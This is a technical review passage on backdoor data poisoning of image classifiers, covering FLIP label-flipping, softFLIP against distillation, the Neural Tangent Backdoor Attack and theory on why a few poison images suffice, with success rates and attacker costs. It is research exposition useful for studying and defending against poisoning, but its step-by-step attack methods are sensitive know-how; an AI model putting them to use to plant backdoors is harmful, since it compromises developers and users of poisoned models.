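In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) returned to the truck and deer task and planted a backdoor without altering any image. The victim trains on clean photographs, some with wrong labels, and never encounters the trigger until an attacker uses it. This could happen when a company pays strangers to label its pictures.

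The attack, called FLIP, works because every mislabelled photograph moves the network's weights in some direction. The attacker can choose a combination of photographs and wrong labels that moves the weights almost as striped trucks labelled "deer" would. FLIP finds this combination in three steps.

First, the attacker trains a network on ordinary poisoned data, here 5,000 striped images of trucks relabelled "deer", and saves its weights at regular intervals. Jha and colleagues call this network the expert.

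Next comes trajectory matching. Starting from a saved set of weights θₖ, the attacker takes one training step on a batch that includes striped trucks and arrives at θₖ₊₁. The attacker then returns to θₖ and takes another step on the same batch with the stripes removed and adjustable labels, arriving at φₖ₊₁. These labels are soft, meaning that each spreads its weight over several classes. The attacker adjusts them to reduce

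$$\frac{\lVert \theta_{k+1} - \phi_{k+1}\rVert^2}{\lVert \theta_{k+1} - \theta_k\rVert^2}$$

The value is 0 if the clean images and altered labels moved the weights exactly as the striped trucks did, and 1 if they did not move the weights at all.

Finally, the attacker turns the soft labels into ordinary ones. The attacker scores each image by how far its strongest wrong label leads the correct one, then flips the labels of the *m* images with the highest scores.

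With 1,000 flipped labels (2% of CIFAR-10) and a sinusoidal trigger of amplitude 6, a ResNet-32 classified 99.4% of striped trucks as deer. Clean accuracy fell from 92.38% to 90.68%, a loss of 1.7 points, though Jha and colleagues also give the loss as 1.8. Most of this loss comes from simply having 1,000 wrong labels. When the team labelled 1,000 random trucks "deer" instead, clean accuracy was 90.95%, but only 16.2% of striped trucks were classified as deer.

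Labelling random trucks "deer" reached 94.9% success only when it covered all 5,000 trucks in the training set. Clean accuracy then fell to 82.97%, a drop almost as large as getting one of the ten classes entirely wrong. A network trained this way should call trucks deer with or without stripes, so the 94.9% success rate is weak evidence of a backdoor.

### FLIP across triggers and networks

Jha and colleagues compared corner, pixel and sinusoidal triggers on ResNet-32, a small network with about half a million parameters. For the corner trigger, they put a 3 × 3 black and white patch in every corner, as Turner and colleagues did. For the pixel trigger, they recoloured three pixels. They then tested other networks and datasets with only the sinusoidal trigger. The table gives attack success rates by the number of flipped labels.

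| Dataset and network | Trigger | 150 | 300 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | Corner patches | 28.4% | 95.3% | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | Sinusoidal | 12.4% | 54.9% | 87.2% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | Three pixels | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.8% | 21.2% | 29.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Sinusoidal | 13.1% | 32.2% | 49.0% | 81.2% | 82.4% |
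| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | Sinusoidal | 2.3% | 9.2% | 21.4% | 48.0% | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | Sinusoidal | 8.2% | 24.7% | 45.4% | 82.2% | 95.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Sinusoidal | 11.9% | 29.9% | 35.8% | 81.9% | 95.3% |

The CIFAR-100 rows use the dataset's 20 broad groups instead of its 100 classes. On Tiny ImageNet, a ResNet-18 reached 56% with 500 flips and barely improved after that.

The pixel trigger was clearly the weakest, but the corner patches' lead over the stripes is less certain. When the victim used Adam, a different training algorithm, the patches led at 300 flips (65.0% against 43.2%) but trailed at 500 (72.7% against 80.6%). Only the stripes were tested on several networks, so it is also unknown whether the triggers rank the same way on a ResNet-18 or a VGG-19.

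VGG-19 was the hardest network to attack. It has about 144 million parameters, compared with 11.4 million for the ResNet-18, but its design also differs, so size may not be the reason.

FLIP doesn't require the attacker to know the victim's network. When the victim trained a ResNet-18 with 1,500 flipped labels, the attack succeeded on 98.0% of striped trucks if the labels were computed with a ResNet-32, and on 82.4% if they were computed with a ResNet-18. Access to the training images matters far more. With 1,000 flips, success was 96.6% when the attacker had 80% of the images, 62.5% with 40% and 15.7% with 20%. Success also fell from 99.4% to 88.9% when the trigger had to turn every class into deer.

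A variant of FLIP called softFLIP targets distillation, in which a developer trains a new "student" network on the soft labels produced by an existing "teacher". An ordinary backdoor does not pass from teacher to student when the student trains on clean images. In one test, 99.9% of triggered images fooled the teacher and 0.20% fooled the student. SoftFLIP skips the last step of FLIP and supplies the soft labels directly. Its success rate on a ResNet-18 student was 98.7%, and it was still 86.1% when Jha and colleagues mixed the altered labels with the true ones, giving the true label 80% of the weight.

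### What each route costs

The next table compares the routes on CIFAR-10. The image counts come from different experiments, so they show only the rough scale. The gradient matching and FLIP results are for attacks on one source class, and the hidden-trigger result is for a task with only two classes.

| Route | Poison examples and success | What an inspector could notice | What the attacker needs |
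|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled patch | About 75 for a working backdoor | A patch and a wrong label | Some images and the class names |
| Hard-to-classify images | 300 or more, with wide variation between tests | Slight distortion and a patch, which can be faint | A similar network and similar data |
| Fixed pattern, correct labels | 20 for 96% (checkerboard) | A faint texture | Target-class images |
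| Hidden trigger | 800 for 82% | Slight distortion | The victim's pretrained network |
| Gradient matching | 500 for 85% | Slight distortion | Training data and a similar network |
| Label flipping | 1,000 for 99% | Wrong labels on unaltered images | Most of the training images |

An attacker who can choose labels has little reason to use anything more elaborate than relabelled poisoning, unless someone will check the labels. FLIP's wrong labels are as visible as those of relabelled poisoning, and there are more of them. But a worker who can't alter images can still use FLIP, and because annotators also make honest mistakes, its wrong labels look somewhat less suspicious.

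Computing time also differs greatly. Yang and Huang's team found that clean-label attacks requiring a substitute network or optimisation generally took between 1,000 and 100,000 seconds (roughly 17 minutes to 28 hours) to produce their poison images on one graphics card. The sine stripes and the checkerboard took less than a tenth of a second. Jha and colleagues put the minimum for FLIP at just under an hour, using one expert instead of the usual 50, which still gave 98.0% success at 1,000 flips.

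## Poison images optimised with a neural tangent kernel

The sampling baseline picks trucks at random and lays the same stripes over each one. Hayase and Oh (ICLR 2023) searched for poison images that plant the same backdoor in far smaller numbers. Using fewer poison images makes them less likely to be found in a spot check of the training set. With 100 poison images among about 8,000 clean ones, someone who inspects 100 images at random has a 71% chance of seeing at least one that is poisoned, compared with 12% if there are only ten.

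The method is called the Neural Tangent Backdoor Attack (NTBA). The attacker still labels every poison image "deer" and still uses the ordinary stripes or patch at test time. The only change is that the attacker now computes the pixels of the poison training images.

### The two-level problem

Let the label for "deer" be +1 and the label for "truck" be −1. The network outputs one number *f*(*x*; θ), where θ stands for its weights, and a positive output means "deer". The attacker sets aside a group of images *V*, which contains clean trucks and deer with their true labels, plus triggered images with the label +1. The attacker then looks for the poison images *P* that solve

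$$\min_{P}\ \frac12\sum_{v\in V}\big(f(v;\theta^*)-y_v\big)^2 \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta \frac12\sum_{i\in D\cup P}\big(f(x_i;\theta)-y_i\big)^2$$

The right-hand part is ordinary training on the clean images *D* and the poison images together. The left-hand part scores the trained network on *V*. The score improves if the backdoor works on the triggered images in *V* and worsens if the network loses accuracy on the clean ones.

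Ten CIFAR images contain 30,720 adjustable pixel values, and testing each combination requires training a new network, so trial and error is impractical. The attacker needs a gradient that shows how each pixel of each poison image affects the final score.

### Why differentiating through training fails

Training is a long series of small calculations, so in principle the chain rule can be used to compute a gradient from the finished network back to the pixels. In 2022, Hayase and Oh rejected this approach because working backwards through the whole training run is slow, even with methods that save memory, and the resulting gradients are too noisy to be useful.

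Later work largely overcame the first obstacle and confirmed the second. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* that the direct method would have to store terabytes of data even for the MNIST digits. Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves the network's state at a few points in training and reruns the steps between them when needed. Its memory use grows only logarithmically with the number of training steps, and it computes exact gradients for models with billions of parameters.

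With standard training routines, however, those gradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful. Engstrom and colleagues had to redesign the training so that its outcome changed more smoothly with the data. Their poisoning of CIFAR-10 then lowered accuracy from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack had lowered it only to 91%. They aimed to reduce accuracy and did not plant a backdoor. An attacker who only contributes data also can't choose the victim's training routine, so backdoor images computed this way would have to work under a routine other than the one used to compute them.

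### Replacing the training run with a formula

Hayase and Oh skip the training run and predict its result. They use the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly training on one image changes the network's output on another. For images *x* and *x*′, it is the dot product of two gradients:

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta)$$

Each gradient lists how the output responds to a small change in each weight, so for a network with 10 million weights it has 10 million entries. A single training step of size η on image *x* with label *y* moves the weights by η(*y* − *f*(*x*)) times the first gradient. The output on *x*′ then changes by about

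$$\eta\,\big(y-f(x)\big)\,K(x,x')$$

If the kernel stays the same throughout training, the output of the fully trained network on any image *v* has a closed form:

$$\tilde f(v) = y^\top K(X,X)^{-1}K(X,v)$$

Here *X* is the whole training set, including the poison images, and *y* is the list of labels. *K*(*X*, *X*) holds the kernel values for all pairs of training images, and *K*(*X*, *v*) holds the values between each training image and *v*. The formula gives each training image a coefficient so that the predictions match all the training labels. To predict the label of *v*, it multiplies each image's coefficient by the kernel value between that image and *v*, then adds the results.

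Suppose the training set has only two images, a clean truck labelled −1 for "truck" and a poison image of a striped truck labelled +1 for "deer". Each has a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.8 with the other. Coefficients of −5 for the clean truck and +5 for the poison image fit both labels. If a new striped truck has a kernel value of 0.5 with the clean truck and 0.6 with the poison image, its predicted output is −2.5 + 3 = 0.5, which is positive, so it is classified as "deer".

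The formula is exact for a network with infinitely wide layers trained on squared error, because its kernel does not change during training. A real network's kernel changes as the weights move, so the formula is only an approximation. It still removes the inner training problem, because the attacker can put *f̃* in place of the trained network and differentiate the score directly with respect to the pixels.

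### Building the poison images

The attack has three parts:

1. Train a network on clean data until it converges, freeze its weights and compute the kernel from them.
2. Add the trigger to every training image to get a pool of candidates. Take the candidate that improves the predicted score most, then the one that adds most to the first, and continue until there are *m* images.
3. Adjust the pixels of all *m* images together to improve the score further.

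The second part is a greedy search, which makes the best choice at each step and never revisits it. It matters because the third part always ended at a solution close to its starting images.

For the third part, Hayase and Oh used L-BFGS-B, an optimiser that estimates both the slope and how it changes. Simpler optimisers such as Adam either progressed very slowly or converged to poor solutions.

The attack was also much stronger when the kernel was computed from the network's weights after one pass through the training data rather than before training. Taking the weights later in training strengthened the attack further, until the network converged.

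Computing the kernel values among the fixed images took about two GPU-hours. Optimising one set of poison images then took 5 to 12 hours on four Nvidia A100 graphics cards. Most of that time went into calculating how the kernel values change with the pixels. In 2022, reordering the derivatives made this calculation more than five times as fast. *On Internal Interfaces in Machine Learning Systems* (Hayase, 2026), a doctoral thesis with an updated version of the paper, reports a speed-up of more than 50 times but gives the same optimisation time of 5 to 12 hours.

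### What happens without each part

Hayase and Oh tested the contribution of each part with ten poison images and the periodic trigger.

| Version of the attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All three parts | 72.1% |
| Kernel of an infinitely wide network | 23.1% |
| Greedy images without optimisation | 16.2% |
| Optimisation from random noise instead of greedy images | 12.0% |
| Kernel from untrained weights | 11.3% |

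The simple attack, using ten randomly chosen images of striped trucks, reached 21.3%. Three of the four reduced versions did worse, though they were meant to improve on it. The version with the infinitely wide kernel did 1.8 points better, but Hayase and Oh don't report the spread over repeated runs, and a gap that small could easily be chance.

Surprisingly, the greedy images did slightly worse than random trucks, even though they were chosen to be the best possible set of real trucks with ordinary stripes according to the kernel. Greedy selection is therefore useful as a starting point for the optimiser but has no clear value by itself.

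The two versions that used other kernels worked well against the kernels that produced them but failed against the real network. Optimising the pixels helps only if the kernel describes the victim's training well.

### Results with stripes and patches

The victim model was a wide residual network, WideResNet-34-5. Hayase and Oh computed the poison images from 80% of the truck and deer images in the CIFAR-10 training set and scored them on the other 20%. They then trained a new network on the same 80% plus the poison images, and measured success on the CIFAR-10 test set.

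The experiments used two triggers, the vertical stripes and a 3 × 3 checkered patch at a random position. The table's "predicted" column gives the success rate when the kernel formula itself classifies the triggered test images. The last column gives the estimated number of random images needed to match the success rate of the optimised ones, interpolated between the measured budgets on a logarithmic scale.

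| Trigger | Poison images | Predicted | Trained network | Same number of random images | Random images needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 1 | 85.2% | 11.0% | 5.9% | about 4 |
| Stripes | 3 | 92.8% | 35.2% | 7.6% | about 17 |
| Stripes | 10 | 95.2% | 72.1% | 21.3% | about 75 |
| Stripes | 30 | 96.4% | 90.7% | 49.6% | about 400 |
| Patch | 3 | 74.1% | 13.8% | 7.1% | about 15 |
| Patch | 10 | 79.8% | 36.0% | 9.8% | about 43 |
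| Patch | 30 | 82.3% | 65.5% | 20.6% | about 84 |

Hayase and Oh's main claim is that their attack reaches 90% success with a tenth of the poison images the baseline needs. This holds for 30 striped images, which reached 90.7% success, compared with 89.3% for 300 random ones. The estimate of 400 is rough because the baseline improves very slowly around that number.

The saving is smaller elsewhere. With stripes, it grows from about fourfold with one image to at least tenfold with 30, but with the patch it shrinks from about fivefold with three images to slightly under threefold with 30.

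Part of the patch's weakness appears before any network is trained. On the images used to design the attack, the patch's success rate under the kernel fell from 99.9% with three poison images to 93.8% with 30. Extra poison images give the optimiser more freedom, so a better search should have done at least as well with 30 as with three. With stripes, the rate was 100% for every number of poison images.

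Hayase and Oh suspect that the search gets stuck. It generally made the stripes fainter, which their theory predicts will strengthen the attack, but it faded the patch only partly in some images and not at all in others.

With stripes, most of the loss in attack success occurs between the kernel's prediction and the real network. The kernel predicted that a single optimised image would cause the network to classify 85.2% of striped test trucks as deer, but it classified only 11.0% that way. The gap shrank to 23 points with ten images and 6 with 30, so the kernel's predictions for this network are fairly good with 30 images but poor with one. The weak result with one image doesn't hold for every network, since one was enough for 100% success on a ConvNeXt trained from scratch on two ImageNet classes.

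The attack also worked less well when the stripes were added to training images than to new ones. With three poison images, it succeeded on 5.6% of the training images and 35.2% of the new ones. Hayase and Oh believe this is because a network's output is harder to change near images it has trained on, but they leave the question open.

### The baseline favours stripes first and patches later

The results for random images show which trigger is easier to learn without any optimisation.

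| Random poison images | Stripes | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5% | 6.2% |
| 1 | 5.9% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 9.8% |
| 30 | 49.6% | 20.6% |
| 100 | 79.1% | 73.4% |
| 300 | 89.3% | 94.3% |
| 1,000 | 95.0% | 98.5% |

Stripes clearly outperform the patch with 10 and 30 poison images, but the patch overtakes them somewhere between 100 and 300. A comparison at a single poison budget could therefore make either trigger look better, depending on the budget.

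The patch probably starts slowly because its position is random. The stripes are the same in every image, but the network has to learn to recognise the patch wherever it appears, and 30 images show it in only a few of the 900 possible positions. With enough examples, the patch has the advantage because it replaces pixels completely, while the truck's texture can obscure faint stripes. Hayase and Oh did not test either explanation.

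An attacker who can fix the patch's position may gain as much from that as from hours of optimisation. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* reports a 69.25% success rate for relabelled poisoning with a fixed patch, using 25 randomly chosen images (0.05% of a CIFAR training set). Hayase and Oh measured 20.6% with 30 random images and 65.5% with 30 optimised ones. The comparison is loose because the networks and the number of classes differ.

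### Two different figures for ten images

Hayase and Oh report two success rates for what appears to be the same experiment. The main results and the ablation give 72.1% for ten striped poison images. A separate test of how much data the attacker needs gives 96.3% for ten images when the attacker knows the full training set.

Hayase's 2026 thesis still contains both numbers and does not explain the difference. The 72.1% figure is better supported, because the main table, the ablation and the text all use it. The 96.3% figure may come from a different run or from settings the paper does not describe.

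The test of the attacker's knowledge is still informative if all four of its results share the same settings:

| Share of the data the attacker knows | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 96.3% |
| 75% | 94.7% |
| 50% | 78.5% |
| 25% | 73.4% |

The attack lost less than two points when the attacker lacked a quarter of the data and 23 points when the attacker lacked three quarters, so the attacker doesn't need every training image. But even a quarter of this training set is about 2,000 correctly labelled images of trucks and deer from the same source as the victim's data, which is far more than the sampling baseline requires.

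### Limits of the attack

Hayase and Oh describe the main limitation as computation that grows with the cube of the number of training images, because the method inverts a matrix with one row and one column per image. With 8,000 images, the greedy selection takes only a few seconds. Full ImageNet has about 160 times as many images, so the same step would take about 4 million times as much computation, and the matrix alone would fill about 13 terabytes in double precision.

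The method also restricts the type of network. The software that computes the kernel did not support batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training and which standard residual networks rely on. The network must also be smooth enough to differentiate twice. Hayase and Oh therefore removed batch normalisation and replaced the usual activation function, which has a sharp corner at zero, with a smooth one called GELU.

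These changes may have produced a weaker classifier than usual. Hayase and Oh report that clean accuracy stayed above 92.6% in the patch experiments, where the classifier only had to tell trucks from deer. Souri and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18 was about as accurate on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, which is a much harder task. It isn't clear whether a more accurate network would be easier or harder to attack.

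The experiments always used the same architecture for the kernel and the victim, so they also don't show how well the poison images transfer to a different one. The images may transfer poorly, since the two kernels that failed in the ablation both described the victim's architecture.

All the experiments involve only two classes, so it is unknown how many poison images the attack would need to make a network label triggered images from all nine other CIFAR-10 classes as "deer". In 2026, Hayase still listed faster kernel methods, batch normalisation and less smooth networks as future work.

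### Few-image attacks since 2022

Some later attacks keep the trigger unchanged and only choose which images to poison. *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy* (2023) is based on the observation that some poison images contribute more to the backdoor than others, which random selection ignores. It also notes that images that suit one attack may not suit another.

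*A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* gives good evidence for that warning. It includes a rule that selects the target-class images that least resemble their class, such as unusual aeroplanes. Applying the rule to relabelled poisoning reduced the patch attack's success rate from 69.25% to 27.55% and the blended-image attack's from 73.01% to 62.66%. When an attacker can change labels, a picture of a cat labelled "aeroplane" works better than a picture of an unusual aeroplane.

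*Diversity Matters* (2026) describes a selection method that requires much less knowledge than NTBA. The attacker runs the training images through a public pretrained network, uses the resulting features to choose which images to poison, and then adds the trigger and changes the labels as usual. The attacker needs access to the clean training set but does not need to know the victim's architecture, weights or training procedure, or to compute a neural tangent kernel.

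Other attacks have higher reported success rates at similar budgets. *Poison in the Well* (2025) presents ShadowPrint, an attack that exceeded 95% success with 0.05% of the training data poisoned, while clean accuracy stayed above 92%. For CIFAR-10, 0.05% of the training data is 25 images.

The checkerboard trigger of Yang and Huang's team is the clearest challenge to NTBA. With 20 correctly labelled images on all of CIFAR-10, it did better than NTBA did with 30 optimised and relabelled images on two classes, and it takes almost no time to compute. NTBA improves the training images for a fixed test-time trigger, whereas the checkerboard attack improves the trigger. An attacker who can choose the trigger therefore has little reason to spend hours on kernel computations, though NTBA could still help one who must use a particular pattern.

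Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a single poison example can be enough to plant a backdoor, even if the attacker has never seen any of the training data. The attacker picks a random direction in the input space, places one example far out along it and gives that example the target label. At test time, the attacker adds a multiple of the same example to any input. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to all the clean images, so they do little to counteract the poison.

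The attacker pays for this ignorance with a very large poison example. For a linear classifier, the proof requires its length *r* to satisfy

$$r > \frac12\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + \frac{4}{C}}\right)$$

where *n* is the number of training examples, *R* is an upper limit on their length and *C* is a setting of the training algorithm. The number τ limits how closely any clean example may line up with the random direction. For 8,000 images of CIFAR size, a 95% chance of meeting that limit requires τ to be about 0.08. The poison example must then be more than 600 times as long as *R*, which no valid image can be.

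That is a worst-case requirement. Peinemann and colleagues reached 100% success with far smaller poison examples in tests on several datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their results show that one poison example can be enough, but they did not study whether a defender could spot it.

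## Why a few poison images are enough

NTBA is based on kernel regression, which has an exact formula for how adding one training image changes the prediction on any other image. Hayase and Oh use this formula to explain why their optimised images work.

### The effect of one added image

The model turns each image into a list of gradients, one per network weight, multiplies each gradient by a coefficient, and adds the results to get its prediction. Many sets of coefficients reproduce all the training labels, and the model uses the set with the smallest norm.

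When we add one poison image, we can split its gradient list into a weighted sum of the clean images' lists and a remainder *u* perpendicular to all of them. The model must still fit the clean labels, so its coefficients can change only along *u*. If the clean model misses the poison image's label by *e*, the model adds *u* × *e*/‖*u*‖² to its coefficients, which corrects the error exactly.

A triggered test image has its own remainder, *v*, and the same change moves its prediction by

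$$\text{shift} = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert^2}\,e$$

Here *u* · *v* is the overlap of the two remainders, ‖*u*‖² is the squared size of the first, and *e* is the residual error, meaning the poison image's label minus the clean model's prediction for it.

A clean training image has no remainder, because its gradient list is already one of the clean lists. So if the poison image is a training truck with a small change, *u* comes entirely from that change. Hayase and Oh also treat *v* as the effect of the test trigger alone, which is only approximately true for a truck outside the training set. The sizes of *u* and *v* measure only the part of each gradient list that the clean images can't reproduce, so they need not match pixel distances.

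### A toy case

The clean model outputs −1 ("truck") for the poison truck image, which is labeled +1 ("deer"), so *e* = 2. Suppose the test trigger has size 1 and the alignment of the two perturbations (the cosine of the angle between *u* and *v*) is 0.3. The overlap is then 0.3‖*u*‖, and the shift is 0.6/‖*u*‖.

A training perturbation of size 1 moves the prediction on a triggered truck from −1 to −0.4, which still means "truck", so the attack fails. A training perturbation of size 0.25 moves it from −1 to +1.4, and the attack succeeds.

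The fainter trigger works better because it leaves the poison truck almost identical to a clean truck with the opposite label, so the model's output has to rise by 2 over the very short distance between them. At test time, the full-strength trigger moves the image much further in roughly the same direction, and the output keeps rising.

This helps only if the training trigger is fainter than the test trigger. If the attacker fades both equally, the shift stays at 0.6 because the sizes cancel.

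With several poison images, each test image is more likely to align well with at least one of them. Any training perturbation smaller than 0.6 would work at an alignment of 0.3, and this bound rises to 1.2 at an alignment of 0.6. An attacker who can add more poison images can therefore use stronger training triggers.

### When a trigger is too faint

By this formula, an almost invisible training trigger would have almost unlimited power. That is because the model fits every label exactly, however large its coefficients have to be. A ridge penalty prevents this by adding λ times the squared norm of the coefficients to the training error. If the penalty leaves *u* and *v* roughly unchanged, the shift becomes

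$$\text{shift} = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert^2+\lambda}\,e$$

For a fixed alignment, this is proportional to ‖*u*‖/(‖*u*‖² + λ), which is largest when ‖*u*‖ = √λ. The table shows the toy model's prediction without a penalty and with a penalty of λ = 0.01, which puts the peak at ‖*u*‖ = 0.1.

| Size of training perturbation | Prediction, no penalty | Prediction, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.41 |
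| 0.25 | +1.4 | +1.07 |
| 0.1 | +5 | +2 |
| 0.05 | +11 | +1.4 |
| 0.01 | +59 | −0.41 |

With the penalty, a perturbation of size 0.01 works no better than one of size 1. The model barely learns the smaller perturbation because fitting its label would take coefficients that are too large. It learns the larger one easily, but with coefficients too small to affect other trucks.

Flynn and colleagues' curve for a linear classifier has the same shape, and their ResNet-18 experiment shows that the effect is not limited to kernels.

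Peinemann and colleagues found a related threshold for linear classifiers. Suppose the poison example lies in a direction in which all clean data are zero, such as a pixel that is always black. One such example is guaranteed to plant the backdoor if its length exceeds 1/√*C*, where *C* is the weight of the training errors relative to the penalty. A stronger penalty means a smaller *C*, so 1/√*C* plays a role similar to √λ.

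The penalty also explains a result that seems to contradict the advantage of faint triggers. In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021) gradually increased the weight of the poison images in training and found that the loss on triggered test images fell faster with larger and more visible triggers. But the researchers changed the trigger in both training and testing. When both triggers have size *s* and the alignment is ρ, the shift is ρ*es*²/(*s*² + λ), which increases with *s*.

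### Fainter triggers in the optimised images

Hayase and Oh measured how far each optimised image was from the nearest clean one. The average distance grew with the number of poison images, as the formula predicts. For the periodic trigger, the optimised change still looked like the test stripes but was fainter and slightly irregular.

This is good evidence that the formula explains what the optimiser does. It is weaker evidence about neural networks, because the optimiser worked on kernel regression, where the formula holds by construction. The networks trained on these images provide independent support, since they learned the backdoor far better than networks trained on the same number of ordinary images of striped trucks.

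### Influence over long distances

The formula also requires the poison image to affect trucks that look quite different from it. Whether it does depends on the kernel. Hayase and Oh compared the neural tangent kernel with the Laplace kernel, which decreases with the distance between two images:

$$K(x,x') = e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert/\sigma}$$

The bandwidth σ controls how quickly it decreases. When σ is very small, the model gives each image the label of its nearest training image, so one poison image can affect only nearby images.

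Poison images were optimised directly against each kernel, starting from random noise, with stripes as the test trigger. One image was enough for 100% success against the neural tangent kernel on the training data. Ten images achieved only 11% against the Laplace kernel. Clean accuracy was 93% in both cases, so the Laplace kernel's resistance did not come from being a worse classifier.

A three-dimensional example shows why a few poison images are enough. Each clean point has coordinates (*x*, *y*, *z*). The *x* coordinate takes every whole value from −100 to 100 and represents the variety of the data. The *y* coordinate is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The *z* coordinate is always 0 in clean data, and the trigger adds 1 to it. The attacker adds one poison point at (0, −1, *z*) with the label +1.

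For the Laplace kernel, the best choice is *z* = 1, which places the poison point on one triggered test point. Only that point changes class, and the poison has almost no effect beyond a distance of about 10. For the neural tangent kernel, the attack gets stronger as *z* approaches 0. At *z* = 0.000001, all 201 triggered points change class, including those 100 units away.

A simple linear model behaves the same way. It predicts *y* plus a weight times the third coordinate, and fitting the poison label requires a weight of 2/*z*. That weight applies equally at every value of *x*, so distance doesn't matter. At *z* = 0.000001 the weight is two million, which even a small ridge penalty would prevent. An ordinary image file also couldn't store such a faint trigger, because it allows only 256 levels per colour value.

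Hayase and Oh conjecture that real networks also have this long reach. They plotted the kernel of an infinitely wide three-layer network and found that it grows with distance, while the Laplace kernel shrinks. However, earlier work they cite proved that the two kinds of kernel are equivalent when all inputs have the same norm, so the difference depends on inputs having different norms. The plotted network is also much simpler than the wide residual network they attacked.

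Under the kernel account, images with the same stripes should align better than images with patches in different places. Stripes should therefore work better than randomly placed patches when few images are poisoned, as they did in the baseline results.

### Spare capacity

A network can learn a backdoor without losing clean accuracy only if it has enough capacity to learn a second rule. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) defines this spare capacity formally. It starts with a classifier that is correct on clean data and considers disjoint sets of inputs that never occur in clean data. The learner can memorise these sets if, for every way of labelling them, one of its available classifiers gives those labels and is still correct on clean data. The memorisation capacity is the largest number of sets the learner can memorise in this way.

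Manoj and Blum prove that a successful backdoor attack exists if and only if the learner can memorise at least one set made up of all the source-class images with a trigger added. They assume that the trigger doesn't change an image's true class and that the learner fits its training data perfectly. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates the result and adds that a memorisation capacity of *k* allows *k* backdoors with different triggers at once.

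Unused directions are the simplest source of capacity. If images have *d* pixel values but clean ones vary in only *s* directions, a linear classifier has a capacity of at least *d* − *s*. Gu and colleagues placed their bright pixel in an always-dark corner, which is one such unused direction. Peinemann and colleagues prove that a poison example in such a direction doesn't change any of a linear model's predictions on clean data.

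Capacity can also be zero, as with a linear classifier whose decision boundary must pass through the origin when the clean data fill a solid convex region around that point. Any tilt of the boundary would then misclassify some clean data.

This theory treats patches and stripes alike. Either can work if the triggered images lie outside the clean data and the network has enough capacity to label them separately, but the theory doesn't predict which one needs fewer images. It explains why a backdoor is possible but not why so few images are enough, because its guarantee on the poison budget is very loose. The number of poisoned images it requires doesn't depend on the size of the clean training set, but it grows with the complexity of the classifier. For a linear classifier on CIFAR images and a 90% success rate, this number is about 30,000, ignoring unknown constants, while real attacks have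 needed a few dozen.

Limiting a classifier's capacity makes backdoors harder to learn. Cinà and colleagues trained simple classifiers on pairs of classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, with 10% poison. Some settings gave high clean accuracy but a weak backdoor. Larger or more visible triggers left fewer such settings.

Manoj and Blum's theory gives a reason why faint triggers are especially affected. A very faint trigger can change the output enough only if the weights are large. If the learner limits its weights to suit the gap between the classes, and the trigger is smaller than that gap, no linear classifier within the limit can fit all the clean and poison images with the required margin, provided there are enough of each.

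### A preference for simple features

A network with the capacity to learn a backdoor won't necessarily learn it. One explanation for why networks do is simplicity bias, their tendency to use the simplest feature that predicts the label. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an extreme form of this on artificial data, where networks relied only on the simplest of several features that each predicted the label perfectly. The paper also proves a version of this result for networks with one hidden layer.

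Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on backdoors in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*. They added a two-layer side branch that ran from the input of a small wide residual network straight to the classifier. They trained both branches together on poisoned CIFAR-10 data and averaged their outputs.

Under all five attacks tested, the side branch had a higher attack success rate than the main network in the early epochs but lower clean accuracy, so it was not simply learning everything faster. With a patch trigger, most poison images formed a tight cluster in the side branch's representations after one epoch, while in the main network many were still near their true classes.

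Simplicity bias should make a patch in a fixed position quick to learn, since one small filter can match the whole pattern. Stripes should also be easy to learn, because a filter that compares neighbouring columns can detect them, and the network can add up many weak responses across the whole image. For a patch in a random position, the network only needs the extra step of checking for a match anywhere in the image.

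Simplicity bias alone can't explain why so few poison images are enough. The 2020 result concerns features that predict every training label, while a trigger appears in only a tiny share of the images, so the network still needs ordinary features to classify the rest. Simplicity also explains little about trigger strength, because fading a pattern doesn't make it simpler.

### Frequency

*Rethinking CNN's Generalization to Backdoor Attack from Frequency Domain* (Rao, Wang and Liu, 2024) argues that networks learn ordinary labels mainly from the low frequencies, which carry an image's broad shapes, and add finer detail later. A poison image's broad shapes don't match its label. But the poison images share the change the trigger makes to their frequencies, so the network memorises that change.

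Rao and colleagues used fixed random noise as the trigger to test which frequencies are easier to exploit. High-frequency noise achieved a high success rate at an intensity of 0.06, while low-frequency noise did worse even at 0.8.

The thirteenfold difference probably overstates the effect. In a related experiment in the paper, the high band contains about four times as many frequency components as the low band. If the noise test used the same bands, the high-frequency noise had twice the norm at the same intensity, and correcting for this brings the advantage closer to sevenfold.

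A small patch contains many frequencies, so this account predicts that its finest detail alone should be enough. Rao and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10. When they kept only the part of the patch's change in the upper half of the frequencies in both directions, the success rate fell only from 99.99% to 99.82%. For stripes, the account predicts that finer ones work better.

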